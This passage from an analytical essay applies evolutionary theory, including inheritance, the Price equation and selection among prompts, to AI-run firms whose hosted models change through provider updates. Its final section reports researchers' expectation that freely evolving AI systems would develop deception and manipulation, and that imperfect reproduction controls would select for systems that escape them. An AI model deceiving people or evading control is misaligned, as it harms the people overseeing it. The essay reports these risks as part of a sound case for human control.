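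However, a mutation normally makes one individual different from the others, and natural selection works on such differences. An update that changes 600 firms in the same way creates no new differences among them. It does set them apart from the 400 firms that rent from other providers, but 600 organisms would never undergo the same mutation at the same time. Daughter firms also get the update from the provider rather than copying it from their parents.

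Another possibility is transfer from one donor to many unrelated recipients. Bacteria can take up genes from bacteria that are not their parents, which biologists call horizontal transfer, and people similarly pick up habits from strangers. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that cultural innovations can spread horizontally through a population much faster than small improvements usually change tools. If the provider is the donor, this explains why an update reaches firms regardless of descent.

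But a bacterium that takes up a gene has its own copy, which it can keep and pass on whatever happens to the donor, whereas a customer of a hosted model receives only answers. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5, customers had no copy to keep using or pass on to a daughter firm. Downloading an open-weight model is a much better example of horizontal transfer than using a hosted one, as is copying a rival's instructions.

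The remaining description, replacement of a part that all the firms share, comes closest to what physically happens. Godfrey-Smith describes groves of quaking aspen in which hundreds or thousands of apparently separate trees grow from one root system. Damage to the roots could affect every tree without any tree passing it to another. According to *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026), many AI models are monolithic and can't generate variation by themselves. Most lasting differences between firms on the same version must therefore come from something else, chiefly the firms' own layers.

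The aspens also suggest an objection, because some biologists count the whole grove as one individual for evolutionary purposes. By the same reasoning, 600 shops on one model would be a single firm, although they have separate owners and bank accounts and compete for the same customers. Unlike an aspen, which can't change its roots, a shop can also move to another provider. And the poster shops may all use the same postal service, but sharing it doesn't make it part of each shop.

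### Whether the model is part of the firm

If the update is described as a change of environment, the model is outside the firm. In the other three descriptions, the model is inside the firm, as its equivalent of genes, something it has acquired, or a part it shares with other firms. The choice of description therefore depends on where the firm ends.

That boundary may reasonably depend on the question. Godfrey-Smith (2012) argues in *Darwinism and cultural change* that different patterns of explanation become relevant at different "grains" of analysis and for different targets. The model belongs in an explanation of why a customer got no refund, since it made the decision, but not in an explanation of what the parent shop gave its daughter, because the parent never had the model to give.

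Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, offers a more definite criterion for when something a lineage has made becomes part of what its members inherit. Transmission must follow a stable rule, so that offspring reliably receive the combined system and differences between the parents' systems reappear in those of their offspring. Dams and tools can outlast their makers and affect later generations, but they typically remain part of the environment because they don't belong to the system that links parents to offspring. The component needn't enter the genes. For example, Rainey imagines a society that gives each child an AI derived from the ones its parents used, with settings or stored information that reflect the parents' use.

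The poster shop's instructions and memory file satisfy this rule, but the hosted model doesn't. A daughter that calls the model gets whatever version the provider serves under that name, regardless of what its parent did with the model. The model better fits what Rainey calls "persistence without descent", where a central AI system continues to exist, changes through retraining and influences selection among its users, but doesn't reproduce.

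A fine-tuned hosted model is a borderline case. A daughter firm that uses its parent's fine-tuned model receives something that reflects the parent's history, but only while the provider keeps that model running and accepts the daughter's requests.

Rainey applies his idea to businesses in one paragraph. He writes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. AI could change this if businesses encoded their routines, accumulated knowledge, training protocols and decision structures in "portable AI architectures", meaning systems that someone could copy into a new setting. Market competition could then favour the organisations that most reliably produce descendants like themselves. A firm that rents its model can copy only part of its system. Rainey calls his analysis speculative and gives no example of a business that has reproduced in this way.

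### Four cases

Suppose the owner opens a daughter shop on Monday, and on Tuesday the provider points the alias that both shops use to a stricter model. Parent and daughter each grant a day-35 refund on Monday and refuse one on Wednesday. They behave alike on both days, but the daughter did not inherit the strictness, because the parent was not yet strict when the daughter opened. If the update were a mutation, the same mutation would have to occur separately in each shop, whereas a changed environment or a replaced shared part would explain the change in both shops with one event.

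Inheritance may still influence what happens next, because both shops have the same notes on past complaints. If those notes make the new model slightly more lenient in the parent shop, they will probably do so in the daughter shop too. The daughter has then inherited a way of responding to the update, much as a fly inherits its norm of reaction.

An update can also make unrelated firms alike, which makes inheritance harder to measure. Suppose half of all shops are strict and half generous, and 80 per cent of daughters have the same policy as their parents. Two unrelated shops agree 50 per cent of the time by chance, so parent and daughter agree 30 percentage points more often. If an update then makes every shop strict, every pair agrees, related or not, and the 30-point difference disappears even if daughters still copy their parents' records as faithfully as before.

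Statistics alone can't show why a poster shop and an unrelated candle shop became equally strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Heredity and Heritability* explains that the methods population geneticists use to assess heritability give no information about the mechanisms that produce a trait in an individual. To find the cause, an observer would need to know which models the shops call and when the provider changed them.

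By contrast, a firm that holds an open-weight model on its own server can pass the model itself to a daughter firm. Lichens, which are partnerships between fungi and algae or photosynthetic bacteria, are a close comparison. Godfrey-Smith notes that a lichen can spread in small packets containing both partners. The fungus can also release spores alone, which form a new lichen only if they meet suitable algae. A daughter firm that receives the weights along with the instructions resembles the packet, while one that receives only instructions and the name of a hosted model resembles the spore.

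If the parent trained its open-weight model on 2,000 past refund decisions, a daughter built from an earlier backup would lack that training, so the trained model counts as inherited. A new release from the original developer changes neither firm until someone installs it. Not all resemblance comes from descent, though, because unrelated firms may have downloaded the same original file. The daughter inherits the parent's choice of that file and any training the parent added.

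The hardest case is a daughter created from its parent's prompts after the update. Suppose the update arrives in June, the daughter opens in July, and both shops are strict. If the parent's records haven't changed since May, the strictness comes from the provider, because a backup from May would produce an equally strict daughter. It looks like inheritance because the parent was already strict when its prompts were copied.

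The answer changes if the parent's agent has meanwhile recorded in the memory file that the shop makes no exceptions after thirty days. The July daughter receives this note, which a daughter built from the May backup would lack. The note may keep the July daughter strict even if the provider reverses the update or the shop moves to a more lenient model, so a change that began outside the lineage has become partly heritable. Experiments by Choi, Hwang and colleagues suggest this could happen in practice, since their agents' new models picked up habits from the old models' records.

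### Lamarckian inheritance

The note in the memory file is an acquired trait, one that the shop developed during its life and then passed on. Biologists associate this kind of inheritance with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. In his theory, as Levins and Lewontin summarise it, giraffes stretched to reach the tops of trees and passed their longer necks to their offspring. A provider's update also gives firms the results of learning without waiting for selection, but it differs from Lamarckian inheritance because the provider does the learning and firms with no connection to one another receive the result. In Lamarck's theory, each giraffe or one of its ancestors did the stretching.

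In Lo and Zhao's model, individuals choose between two actions, and in each generation the environment makes one of them succeed. Individuals that chose the other action leave no offspring. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals the probability that the action will succeed.

In one simulation, this probability rises permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already behaves in the new ideal way, and all the others belong to a lineage that still follows the old one. Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, so the population adapts only as the small lineage outgrows the large one. Under Lamarckian evolution, the large lineage also learns. If f is the share of its members choosing the action and λ is the fraction of the remaining gap that it closes in each generation, then

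next f = f + λ × (0.6 − f).

With λ at 0.1, f rises from 0.4 to 0.42 and then to 0.438. Lo and Zhao measure how much growth the population loses because its behaviour is not ideal. Selection alone takes 125 generations on average to cut this loss to a tenth of its starting value, while selection and inherited learning together take 11.

Learning still stays within a lineage. Members of the large lineage behave better because their ancestors learned, but nothing they learn reaches the small lineage. Selection between the two continues, though it weakens as they become more alike. Lo and Zhao also study agents that generate and test variants of themselves, and the resulting improvements pass to descendants too. A provider-pushed update would alter both lineages in the same generation, regardless of ancestry, and none of the paper's mechanisms includes such a step.

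The difference matters especially when the lesson is wrong. In another version of the model, the large lineage learns towards a mistaken target. The population eventually recovers because the small lineage never learns the mistake and outgrows the large one. If an update taught both lineages the same mistake, selection would have no firms with the correct behaviour to favour, except any that rent from another provider. The model is theoretical and omits mutation, so its figures don't predict how fast real firms would adapt.

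Rainey uses the term differently when he writes that retraining a central AI system resembles Lamarckian inheritance. His lineage is the succession of versions of that system, and a later version can keep what an earlier one gained. A poster shop that rents one version after another isn't descended from any of them. An update can therefore be Lamarckian for the model and still be imposed from outside on the firms that use it.

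### Fidelity of inheritance and a firm's own character

Godfrey-Smith treats populations that meet Lewontin's three conditions as better or worse examples of Darwinian evolution, and compares them on several scales. Two are particularly relevant to updates. The first is the fidelity of inheritance, or how closely offspring resemble their parents. The second is how far differences in reproductive success depend on the members' own character rather than on their circumstances.

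A computer can copy an instruction file perfectly, so the firm's own layer can score very high on fidelity. How closely a daughter firm's behaviour matches its parent's also depends on when the parent is observed. Suppose the poster shop does well in the spring because its agents are generous and customers come back. By July it has earned enough to found a daughter, but the June update has made its agents strict. The daughter closely resembles the parent as it is in July, but is much less like the shop that earned the money in the spring. Natural selection can spread whatever made the parent successful only if the daughter resembles the parent as it was in the spring.

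Whether a firm's success comes from its own character also depends on where the firm's boundary is drawn. Two shops with identical instructions might rent models from different providers. One provider's update improves its customer's product descriptions, and that shop earns enough to found two daughter shops while the other founds none. The successful shop owes its daughters to its own character if the model is part of the firm, but to luck if the model is part of the environment, as it would if a new bus stop had brought in the extra customers.

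The choice of provider lies between these two views because the shop records it in its own layer and passes it to its daughters. If one provider's models remain better for selling posters over many releases, daughters inherit a lasting advantage by copying the model name. If the lead changes with every release, a choice that helped the parent may not help its daughters and may even hurt them.

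## Separating selection from imposed change with the Price equation

Selection and a provider-pushed update can move the same average in the same month, in the same or opposite directions. The Price equation splits the total change into the part due to some firms leaving more daughters than others and the part due to daughters differing from their parents.

George Price introduced the equation in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), mainly for genes, but remarked that it also suits other kinds of selection. In his example, a student's chance of passing a course varies with IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, a single term gives the difference in average IQ between the students who enter and those who finish. If IQs do change, the calculation needs a second term. A model update resembles a change in the students' IQs halfway through the course. Price published a more general version,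 meant to apply to selection of any sort, in *Extension of Covariance Selection Mathematics* (1972).

### The two terms

In words, the change in a population's average equals a selection term plus a transmission term. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives it in this form:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w × Δz)/w̄

The symbols have the following meanings for AI-run firms:

- z is a parent firm's value for some measurable trait, and z̄ is the average of z over all the parent firms.
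- Δz̄ is the average value among the daughters minus the average among the parents.
- w is a firm's fitness, here the number of daughters it leaves, and w̄ is the average of w.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait: the average of w × z, minus w̄ × z̄. It is positive if firms with high trait values tend to leave more daughters.
- Δz, without the bar, is the average value among one firm's daughters minus that firm's own value.
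- E stands for the average over all the parent firms.

In a hypothetical example, four firms rent the same hosted model and spend part of their surplus, the money left after expenses, on opening copies of themselves. Each firm's agents decide how much to spend, guided by that firm's own instructions and notes.

| Firm | Share of surplus spent on copies (z) | Daughters (w) | w × z |
|---|---|---|---|
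| A | 10% | 1 | 10 |
| B | 20% | 1 | 20 |
| C | 30% | 2 | 60 |
| D | 40% | 4 | 160 |
| Average | 25% | 2 | 62.5 |

The covariance is 62.5 − 2 × 25, or 12.5, and dividing it by the average of two daughters per firm gives 6.25. If every daughter spends the same share as its parent, the transmission term is zero and the average rises from 25 to 31.25 per cent. Listing the eight daughters confirms this. One spends 10 per cent, one 20, two 30 and four 40, for a total of 250 and an average of 31.25. Firm D, one of the four parents, produced half of the daughters.

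This calculation counts only daughters. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?*, which applies the equation to changes in writing, notes that fitness can also mean an individual's persistence. If the four parents stay open and count as their own successors, their fitness values become 2, 2, 3 and 5, and selection raises the average by 4.17 points instead of 6.25. Either method works if the observer uses it consistently.

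The same equation separates the two ways poster shops became stricter about refunds. The rise from 50 to 60 per cent in one generation, when strict shops left more daughter shops, came entirely through the selection term. In the overnight update, every shop had a fitness of 1, so the covariance was zero and the whole 50-point rise came through the transmission term.

### Four updates to the same firms

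Now suppose the provider updates the model after the eight daughters have opened. The observer records the parents' spending before the update and the daughters' spending after it. Selection contributes 6.25 points in every case, because the parents' original values and numbers of daughters are the same. The transmission term is the average change per daughter.

**A uniform cut.** The new model is more cautious, and every firm spends 8 points less. The transmission term is −8, so the average falls by 1.75 points, to 23.25 per cent. Firm D's daughters still spend the most and firm A's daughter the least. The parent-daughter regression measures this resemblance by fitting a straight line to a plot with each parent's original value on the horizontal axis and the average of its daughters on the vertical axis. The slope is 1, so a 10-point gap between two parents reappears as a 10-point gap between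 their daughters.

**Levelling.** The firms' notes have no effect on the new model, which spends 20 per cent in every firm. Firm A's daughter rises by 10 points, B's is unchanged, C's two daughters each drop by 10 and D's four each drop by 20. The changes sum to −90 points, or −11.25 per daughter, and the average falls by 5. The slope is 0 and no variation is left.

In a reversal, the new model leads firms with a record of heavy spending to save and firms with a record of saving to expand, so 10 becomes 40, 20 becomes 30, 30 becomes 20 and 40 becomes 10. The changes add up to −100 points, or −12.5 per daughter, and the average falls by 6.25. The slope is −1. Daughters still differ as much as their parents did, but the biggest spender has the most frugal daughters.

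The spending cut is only partial if firms C and D have pinned the old version and their daughters copy that setting. Only A and B, which have one daughter each, use the updated model and spend 8 points less. Their two daughters lose 16 points in total, which averages to −2 across all eight daughters, and the overall average rises by 4.25. Half of the parents used the updated model, but only a quarter of the daughters do. As *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) points out, a parent that reproduces little also contributes little to the transmission term.

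| Update | Selection | Transmission | Net change | Parent-daughter slope | Variance among the four types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +6.25 | 0 | +6.25 | 1 | 125 |
| Uniform cut | +6.25 | −8 | −1.75 | 1 | 125 |
| Levelling | +6.25 | −11.25 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversal | +6.25 | −12.5 | −6.25 | −1 | 125 |
| Partial cut | +6.25 | −2 | +4.25 | 1.32 | 221 |

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the table counts each of the four types once. The partial cut reduces spending only for the two lowest spenders, which widens the gap between them and the other two. This increases the variance and makes the slope exceed 1.

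The uniform cut, the levelling and the reversal all reach every firm at the same moment but leave slopes of 1, 0 and −1, so simultaneity alone doesn't destroy inheritance. Inheritance depends on whether an update shifts the firms' values by the same amount, erases the differences between them or reorders them. A real update would probably do some of each, since one model change has made some prompts work better and others worse.

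Frank also derives another version of the equation in which this is easier to see. With z′ for the average value among a firm's daughters,

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z′)/w̄ + E(Δz).

The first term now measures how much of the parents' success is reflected in the daughters' behaviour. Here it equals the original 6.25 times the slope, which gives 6.25 for the uniform cut, 0 for levelling, −6.25 for the reversal and 8.25 for the partial cut. The last term is an average that weights the four parent firms equally, however many daughters they left. For the reversal it is zero, because the changes of +30, +10, −10 and −30 sum to zero. The average among the daughters still falls, because the firm with the most daughters passed on a record that has the opposite effect under the new model.

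### Why the split doesn't identify causes

The Price equation holds for any numbers, because it only rearranges the definition of an average. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that a team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, accepts the comparison but replies that a child learning the game needs to be told this. In his view, the equation defines selection, and prediction requires a more specific model.

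An observer also cannot apply the Price equation repeatedly to forecast later generations, because it tracks only averages, as *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution* (2013) explains. After the uniform cut, firm A's daughter spends 2 per cent, but the calculation doesn't show how many daughters a firm that spends 2 per cent will leave.

Besides updates, the transmission term includes copying errors, lessons that a daughter firm's agents learn, edits by an owner, and accidents such as Frank's example of a lightning strike. *Quantifying the Selective, Stochastic, and Complementary Drivers of Institutional Evolution*, which uses the equation to study online communities, labels everything outside the selection term "stochastic forces". That label would mislead here because random errors tend to cancel out across many firms, whereas an update can push all of them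 the same way.

The result also depends on which trait the observer chooses. If z were the spending limit written in a firm's instructions rather than the money its agents spend, none of the four updates would change z. The transmission term would then be zero, even though the provider had changed the firms' behaviour.

The selection term does not show that spending caused firms to be copied. Firm D may have had a rich owner who told its agents to spend freely and also paid for the copies himself, and the covariance would still be 12.5. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, argue that the equation's terms can represent causes only under added assumptions about what causes what. Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that their account sets aside hidden common causes, such as firm D's owner, which can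 make the effects impossible to estimate.

In 1970 Price wrote that recognising the covariance was no help with numerical calculation but a great help in reasoning about evolution. Three years later, according to *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory*, he told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from the properties of the population. For the four firms, for example, the covariance of 12.5 is the slope (0.1 more daughters for each extra point of spending) multiplied by the variance in spending (125). Doubling the slope and halving the variance would give the same covariance. An update that widens the gaps in spending between firms can therefore make selection look stronger in the next generation, even if the market rewards each point of spending as before.

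### Mistaking an update for selection

A heritable trait can change mainly for reasons other than selection. The wild Soay sheep on the Scottish islands of St Kilda have become smaller, and their weight is heritable. *The Dynamics of Phenotypic Change and the Shrinking Sheep of St. Kilda* (2009) divides the change in average weight into all its contributing processes and finds that selection explains little of it. Most of the decline came from ecological processes, and the researchers attribute it to environmental change.

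Someone who follows only the average across AI-run firms could make the same mistake. Suppose an update makes each of the four firms spend 6.25 points more, and every firm leaves two daughters. The average rises from 25 to 31.25 per cent, exactly as it did through selection. Figures for individual firms would show which process was responsible, because selection leaves daughters at the old values of 10, 20, 30 and 40 in new proportions, while the update creates values such as 16.25 that no firm had before. An update that lowers spending can cancel the effect of selection on the average. If every firm spends 6.25 points less while firm D leaves its four daughters, the average stays at 25 per cent.

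Measuring the parents too late causes a worse error. In the reversal example, the firms that spent most left the most daughters, and the provider's update then reversed the order of spending. Suppose the observer first surveys the firms after the update. Firm D, which left four daughters, now spends 10 per cent, and Firm A, which left one, spends 40. The parents still average 25 per cent, the daughters average 18.75, and each daughter spends exactly what its parent spends. The observer would wrongly infer strong selection for frugal firms, with perfect inheritance.

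A survey taken after the levelling update would show no variation and hence no selection. After the partial cut, the estimate of selection would be 8.25 points instead of 6.25. Only the uniform cut would leave the estimate correct. An observer therefore needs the parents' values from when they were earning their daughters, and a record of each firm's parent.

### The sister-firm test

Old records show how much the daughters changed, but not how much of that change the update caused. Frank (2026), in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*, explains that such a split has a causal meaning only when the analyst chooses a what-if comparison and specifies what to hold fixed. Here the analyst compares a firm that received the update with the same firm without it. A firm can't be in both situations at once, but comparing sister firms copied from one parent, some with the update and some without,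 comes close.

*Host–parasite coevolution* makes a similar comparison by calculation. It works out how well the next generation of parasites would do against the hosts as they were, and then how well it does against the hosts as they have become. The difference is the effect of the changed environment. For firms, a pinned version can keep the old conditions available. The test would run as follows:

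1. Copy one parent's records into three daughter firms on the same day, with equal amounts of money.
2. Let one daughter call the provider's model through an alias and another call it by the pinned name of the same version. Have the remaining daughter use a different provider's model. Draw lots to decide which daughter gets which.
3. Measure the trait several times before the update.
4. When the provider points the alias to a new model, change nothing else, and measure the trait again.
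5. Subtract the pinned sister's change from the alias sister's change. The result is the estimated effect of the update.

These invented results illustrate the calculation:

| Sister firm | Spending before | Spending after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias | 30% | 21% | −9 |
| Pinned version | 30% | 29% | −1 |
| Other provider | 26% | 25% | −1 |

The update's estimated effect is −9 − (−1), or −8 points. All three sisters lost at least one point, which suggests a shared cause, such as a slow season. The sister with the other provider started from a different level, so only its change is comparable, and that change serves as a check on the pinned sister. If the pinned sister had fallen by 5 points while the sister with the other provider fell by 1, the observer should suspect that the first provider had also changed its servers or filters, which pinning doesn't prevent.

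The observer needs more than one family to tell whether an update shifts, erases or reorders the differences between firms. If A, B, C and D each open a set of sisters, the observer can plot every alias sister's spending after the update against that of its pinned sister. A slope near 1 means the update shifted spending by a similar amount in every family, a slope near 0 means it erased the differences, and a negative slope means it reversed the order. The partial cut wouldn't show up in this plot, because drawing lots breaks any link between a firm's success and whether it pins. To find it, the observer has to check which firms in the ordinary population had pinned.

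Two copies of a firm will drift apart even on the same model, because model outputs are partly random and the copies serve different customers. Comparing more families helps rule out chance. If the update had no effect, the alias sister would be as likely to fall less than its pinned sister as to fall further, and the difference would go in the same direction in all of ten independent families only about 2 times in 1,024.

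The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Without the update, the sisters would have changed by the same amount. The repeated measurements beforehand test this, because sisters that were already moving apart make a poor comparison.
- The pinned model stayed as it was, and the other provider didn't release an update of its own in the same weeks. A nightly set of standard requests to each model would help to detect such changes.
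- The sisters don't affect each other. Two poster shops that compete for the same customers break this rule, because a customer whom one shop turns away may buy from the other, and the gap between them then overstates the effect.
- Nobody changes groups. An owner who dislikes the new model may move the alias sister back to the old one, so the observer should compare the sisters according to the original draw. Firms that close belong in the report too, since leaving them out could remove the cases that the update harmed most.

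Without a draw, hidden common causes can again bias the comparison. An observer might compare sister firms where the owner had pinned one and left the other on an alias. Their shared parent removes many differences, but the owner had some reason for treating them differently. Perhaps the pinned firm handled the most valuable orders and had stricter instructions, in which case its spending might have held steady with or without the update.

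The test can also show how much of an update's effect has entered a firm's own records. After the last measurement, the observer runs a copy of the alias sister's records on the old pinned model. If spending returns from 21 to 29 per cent, the whole effect came from the new model. If it returns only to 27, the remaining 2 points probably come from notes and habits that the firm acquired under the new model, and its daughters can inherit those. All of this requires the old version to stay available. Sixty days' notice of its retirement may leave time to measure spending or refunds, but probably not to wait for the sisters to found daughters.

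## Whether provider-pushed updates prevent AI-run firms from evolving

A model that retires before a firm can found daughters spoils an experiment. It may also leave natural selection too little time to work, which suggests an argument against the evolution of AI-run firms:

1. Selection can build up improvements over many rounds only in traits that pass from firm to firm.
2. The traits that decide whether an AI-run firm succeeds lie mainly in the hosted model.
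3. Providers replace the model before selection has time to accumulate anything.
4. AI-run firms will therefore not evolve in the traits that decide their success.

The argument concerns cumulative selection, in which each round starts from whatever the previous one kept. A single round can only change the mix of existing types. The conclusion is consistent with firms evolving in minor ways, such as how they word thank-you notes, but Patel and Gwern have much larger changes in mind.

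### Selection without daughter firms

Markets can select among firms that never reproduce. Suppose 100 poster shops open, half strict about refunds and half generous, and none of them starts another shop. Each month 95 per cent of the strict shops and 90 per cent of the generous ones stay in business. After a year about 27 strict and 14 generous shops remain, and the strict share has risen from 50 to 66 per cent. Differences in growth have a similar effect. If no shop closes, but strict shops' sales grow by 5 per cent a month while generous shops' sales stay flat, strict shops make 64 per cent of all sales by the end of the year.

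The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter rely heavily on growth of this kind in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). In their models, profitable firms invest and expand while unprofitable ones shrink, so the profitable firms' ways of working account for a growing share of the industry's output without any firm having to leave offspring.

Survival and growth alone can't produce anything that the original 100 shops lacked. For improvements to accumulate, the surviving shops must also change and keep the profitable changes. A shop that tries a new refund rule every month for ten years and keeps the good ones can end up with very different rules from those it started with. Nelson and Winter's firms do something like this when they search for better methods.

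Requiring a trait to pass from firm to firm is therefore too strict. The trait has to last, but it can last in one long-lived firm as well as in a line of daughter firms. This looser requirement makes little difference if the trait comes from a hosted model. If a shop outlived its rivals because its model refused late refunds, the shop and its daughter firms lose that advantage when an update makes the model lenient.

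### Routines and the model that performs them

Nelson and Winter use the word "routine" for any regular way of doing things in a firm, from running a machine to hiring staff or setting the advertising budget. In their theory, routines act like genes in biology. They persist and shape what the firm does, and a company that builds a second plant tries to reproduce the routines of the first. Employees remember much of a routine only by carrying it out and couldn't write all of it down, so routines are hard to copy and can change when the people who perform them leave.

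The poster shop's owner can copy the written part of the refund routine exactly, but the unwritten part depends on the hosted model that carries it out, which the provider controls. An update is like replacing the whole staff overnight with people who have read the same manual. Human firms usually lose staff a few at a time, so experienced employees can show newcomers how things are done.

The claim that success lies mainly in the model has some support. In Andon Labs' vending simulation, Claude Opus 4.6 earned far more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same tools and instructions. But that result compares businesses on different models. Even if the model accounts for nearly everything a shop can do, it may not explain why the shop outlasts a rival on the same model, since the lasting differences between the two lie chiefly in their own layers.

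In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested how selection acts on written instructions while the model stays fixed. They ran populations of 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent attempted the same arithmetic problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

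The researchers ran two markets. In one, a wrong answer cost 500 units, so three in a row bankrupted a new agent. In the other, mistakes were free but every token of output cost one unit. Agents in that market began by writing 309 tokens on average, and an agent writing that much lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. The researchers replaced each bankrupt agent with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of one from the five most profitable survivors. The agents didn't know the payment rules, received no feedback and had no memory.

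Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over the 25 rounds, on average across ten runs, in the market where mistakes cost money. Successful prompts there contained lines such as "Double-check your calculations". In the market where tokens cost money, answers shrank to 160 tokens and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 per cent, although nothing penalised accuracy. Successful prompts in that market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

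In a third set of runs, the researchers removed two random agents each round and copied random survivors. Accuracy rose from 38 to 67 per cent. This could be chance, but repeated rewriting may also tend to produce more careful prompts. If it does, selection accounts for only about half of the rise to 94 per cent. The fall to 10 per cent is also more striking, because rewriting seems to have pushed accuracy up.

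The experiment is strong evidence against the idea that only the model matters, because prompts alone moved a population in opposite directions. But the task was very simple. The prompts mostly determined whether the model wrote out the steps of the sum, which it had already learned to do in training.

Pilgrim and colleagues point out that the link between answer length and accuracy also came from the model, since it appeared in all three sets of runs. If an update enabled the model to multiply five-digit numbers without writing out the steps, the calculators that skip those steps would become accurate as well as cheap to run, with no change to their prompts. An update can therefore change how useful an inherited instruction is without changing the instruction itself.

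### Generations between two updates

A generation is the time from a shop's opening to its daughter's opening. Copying the shop's records takes minutes, but the shop must also earn the daughter's starting capital. If a daughter needs $1,000 and the parent has $50 a week left after expenses, a generation lasts 20 weeks.

The speed of selection depends on how many generations fit between updates and how much more successful one type is than the other. If the favoured type leaves w₁ daughters per firm and the other leaves w₂, then after n generations

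ratio of favoured to other firms = starting ratio × (w₁/w₂)ⁿ.

In the earlier example, strict shops left 1.2 daughters each and generous shops 0.8, so the ratio of strict to generous shops grew by a factor of 1.5 each generation. At that rate, a type that starts at 10 per cent of the population needs 11 generations to reach 90 per cent. The table shows how far such a type spreads before an update if models last 8 weeks, as Gemini 3.7 Flash did, or about a year, as Claude Opus 4.1 did.

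| Length of a generation | Generations in 8 weeks | Share after 8 weeks | Generations in 52 weeks | Share after 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 8 | 74% | 52 | Over 99.9% |
| 4 weeks | 2 | 20% | 13 | 96% |
| 20 weeks | 0 | 10% | 2 | 20% |
| 52 weeks | 0 | 10% | 1 | 14% |

Firms that copy themselves monthly could thus go through a nearly complete takeover on a single pinned model, while firms that need 20 weeks to copy themselves would hardly have started. A takeover requires fewer generations when selection is stronger. In the market that punished mistakes, Pilgrim and colleagues replaced fewer than 20 agents per run on average, less than one full turnover of the population.

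Updates probably do come too soon for today's AI-run firms to evolve, but mainly because the firms reproduce so slowly. All fifteen businesses in Andon Labs' test lost money, and a firm that loses money can't pay to set up a copy of itself. An investor could shorten a generation to minutes by funding the copies, but the investor would then decide which firms multiplied.

Also, not every update undoes the effects of selection. A uniform shift, like the uniform cut in the spending example, keeps the firms in the same order, so the argument holds only if updates erase or reverse the differences between firms.

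Rapid selection can make a reversal more damaging. Suppose 1,000 shops, half strict and half generous, copy themselves weekly at the rates above while their total number stays the same. After 17 generations, about one generous shop is left. If an update then makes generosity profitable, there are almost no generous shops to copy, and the population has to wait for a generous newcomer or for an owner to rewrite a shop's instructions.

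The argument that provider-pushed updates prevent AI-run firms from evolving doesn't hold in general. It does hold for behaviour that a firm's own records don't control, if updates disrupt that behaviour faster than firms can multiply.

### Organisational ecology and changes in incumbents

Provider-pushed updates also pose a problem for organisational ecology, a theory in which selection matters a great deal. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman founded it with *The Population Ecology of Organizations* (1977). They argued that populations of organisations change largely because old ones fail and different ones replace them. Many theories of the time instead explained the variety of organisations by their ability to adapt. Hannan and Freeman argued that firms find it hard to adapt because they have sunk money into equipment and trained staff, their managers see only part of the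 situation, their departments defend their budgets, and laws make it costly to enter or leave a market.

Hannan and Freeman added in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984) that selection favours firms that are hard to change. Customers and investors prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, a firm has to reproduce the same structure every day, which makes the structure hard to alter. They distinguished peripheral features from four core ones: the organisation's stated goals, forms of authority, core technology and marketing strategy. A firm that changes its core has to relearn much of its business and, like a new firm, runs a higher risk of failure.

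A hosted model is a large part of an AI-run firm's core technology, and a provider can change it overnight for every customer on an alias, without any manager having to overcome internal resistance or any firm having to close. The premise that incumbents rarely change is therefore false for traits that come from the model. A researcher who counted foundings and failures would find none that could explain the population's new behaviour.

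Structural inertia may still describe the rest of the firm. A firm can rewrite its own instructions in minutes, which suggests very little inertia, yet Kim found that most public projects replaced a retired model only after the shutdown date. Hannan and Freeman also measured inertia relative to how fast the environment changes, so a firm that revises its prompts twice a year is slow by their measure if its model changes every two months.

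If their point about core changes holds, and an imposed change of core technology is as risky as one the firm chooses, closures should rise in the months after an update, and rise more among the firms that received it than among those renting models from other providers. An update would then change all incumbents first and lead to selection among them afterwards. To check this, a researcher would need closure dates and a record of which model each firm was using.

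### Breeder and ecosystem scenarios

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels ask whether AI systems themselves can evolve. Their answer depends on who controls reproduction. The abstract, reprinted by The Living Library, defines evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. The researchers expect cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation in the ecosystem scenario, because selfish replication has produced them even in very simple digital systems.

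The researchers don't regard breeding AI systems as safe either. Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes the paper in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, where a figure compares breeding AI with breeding farm animals. Farmers selected animals for traits that left people in control of their reproduction, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may weaken control. Any imperfect attempt to restrict reproduction also selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The researchers therefore want the reproduction of AI systems to stay under central human control, which they think must be complete.

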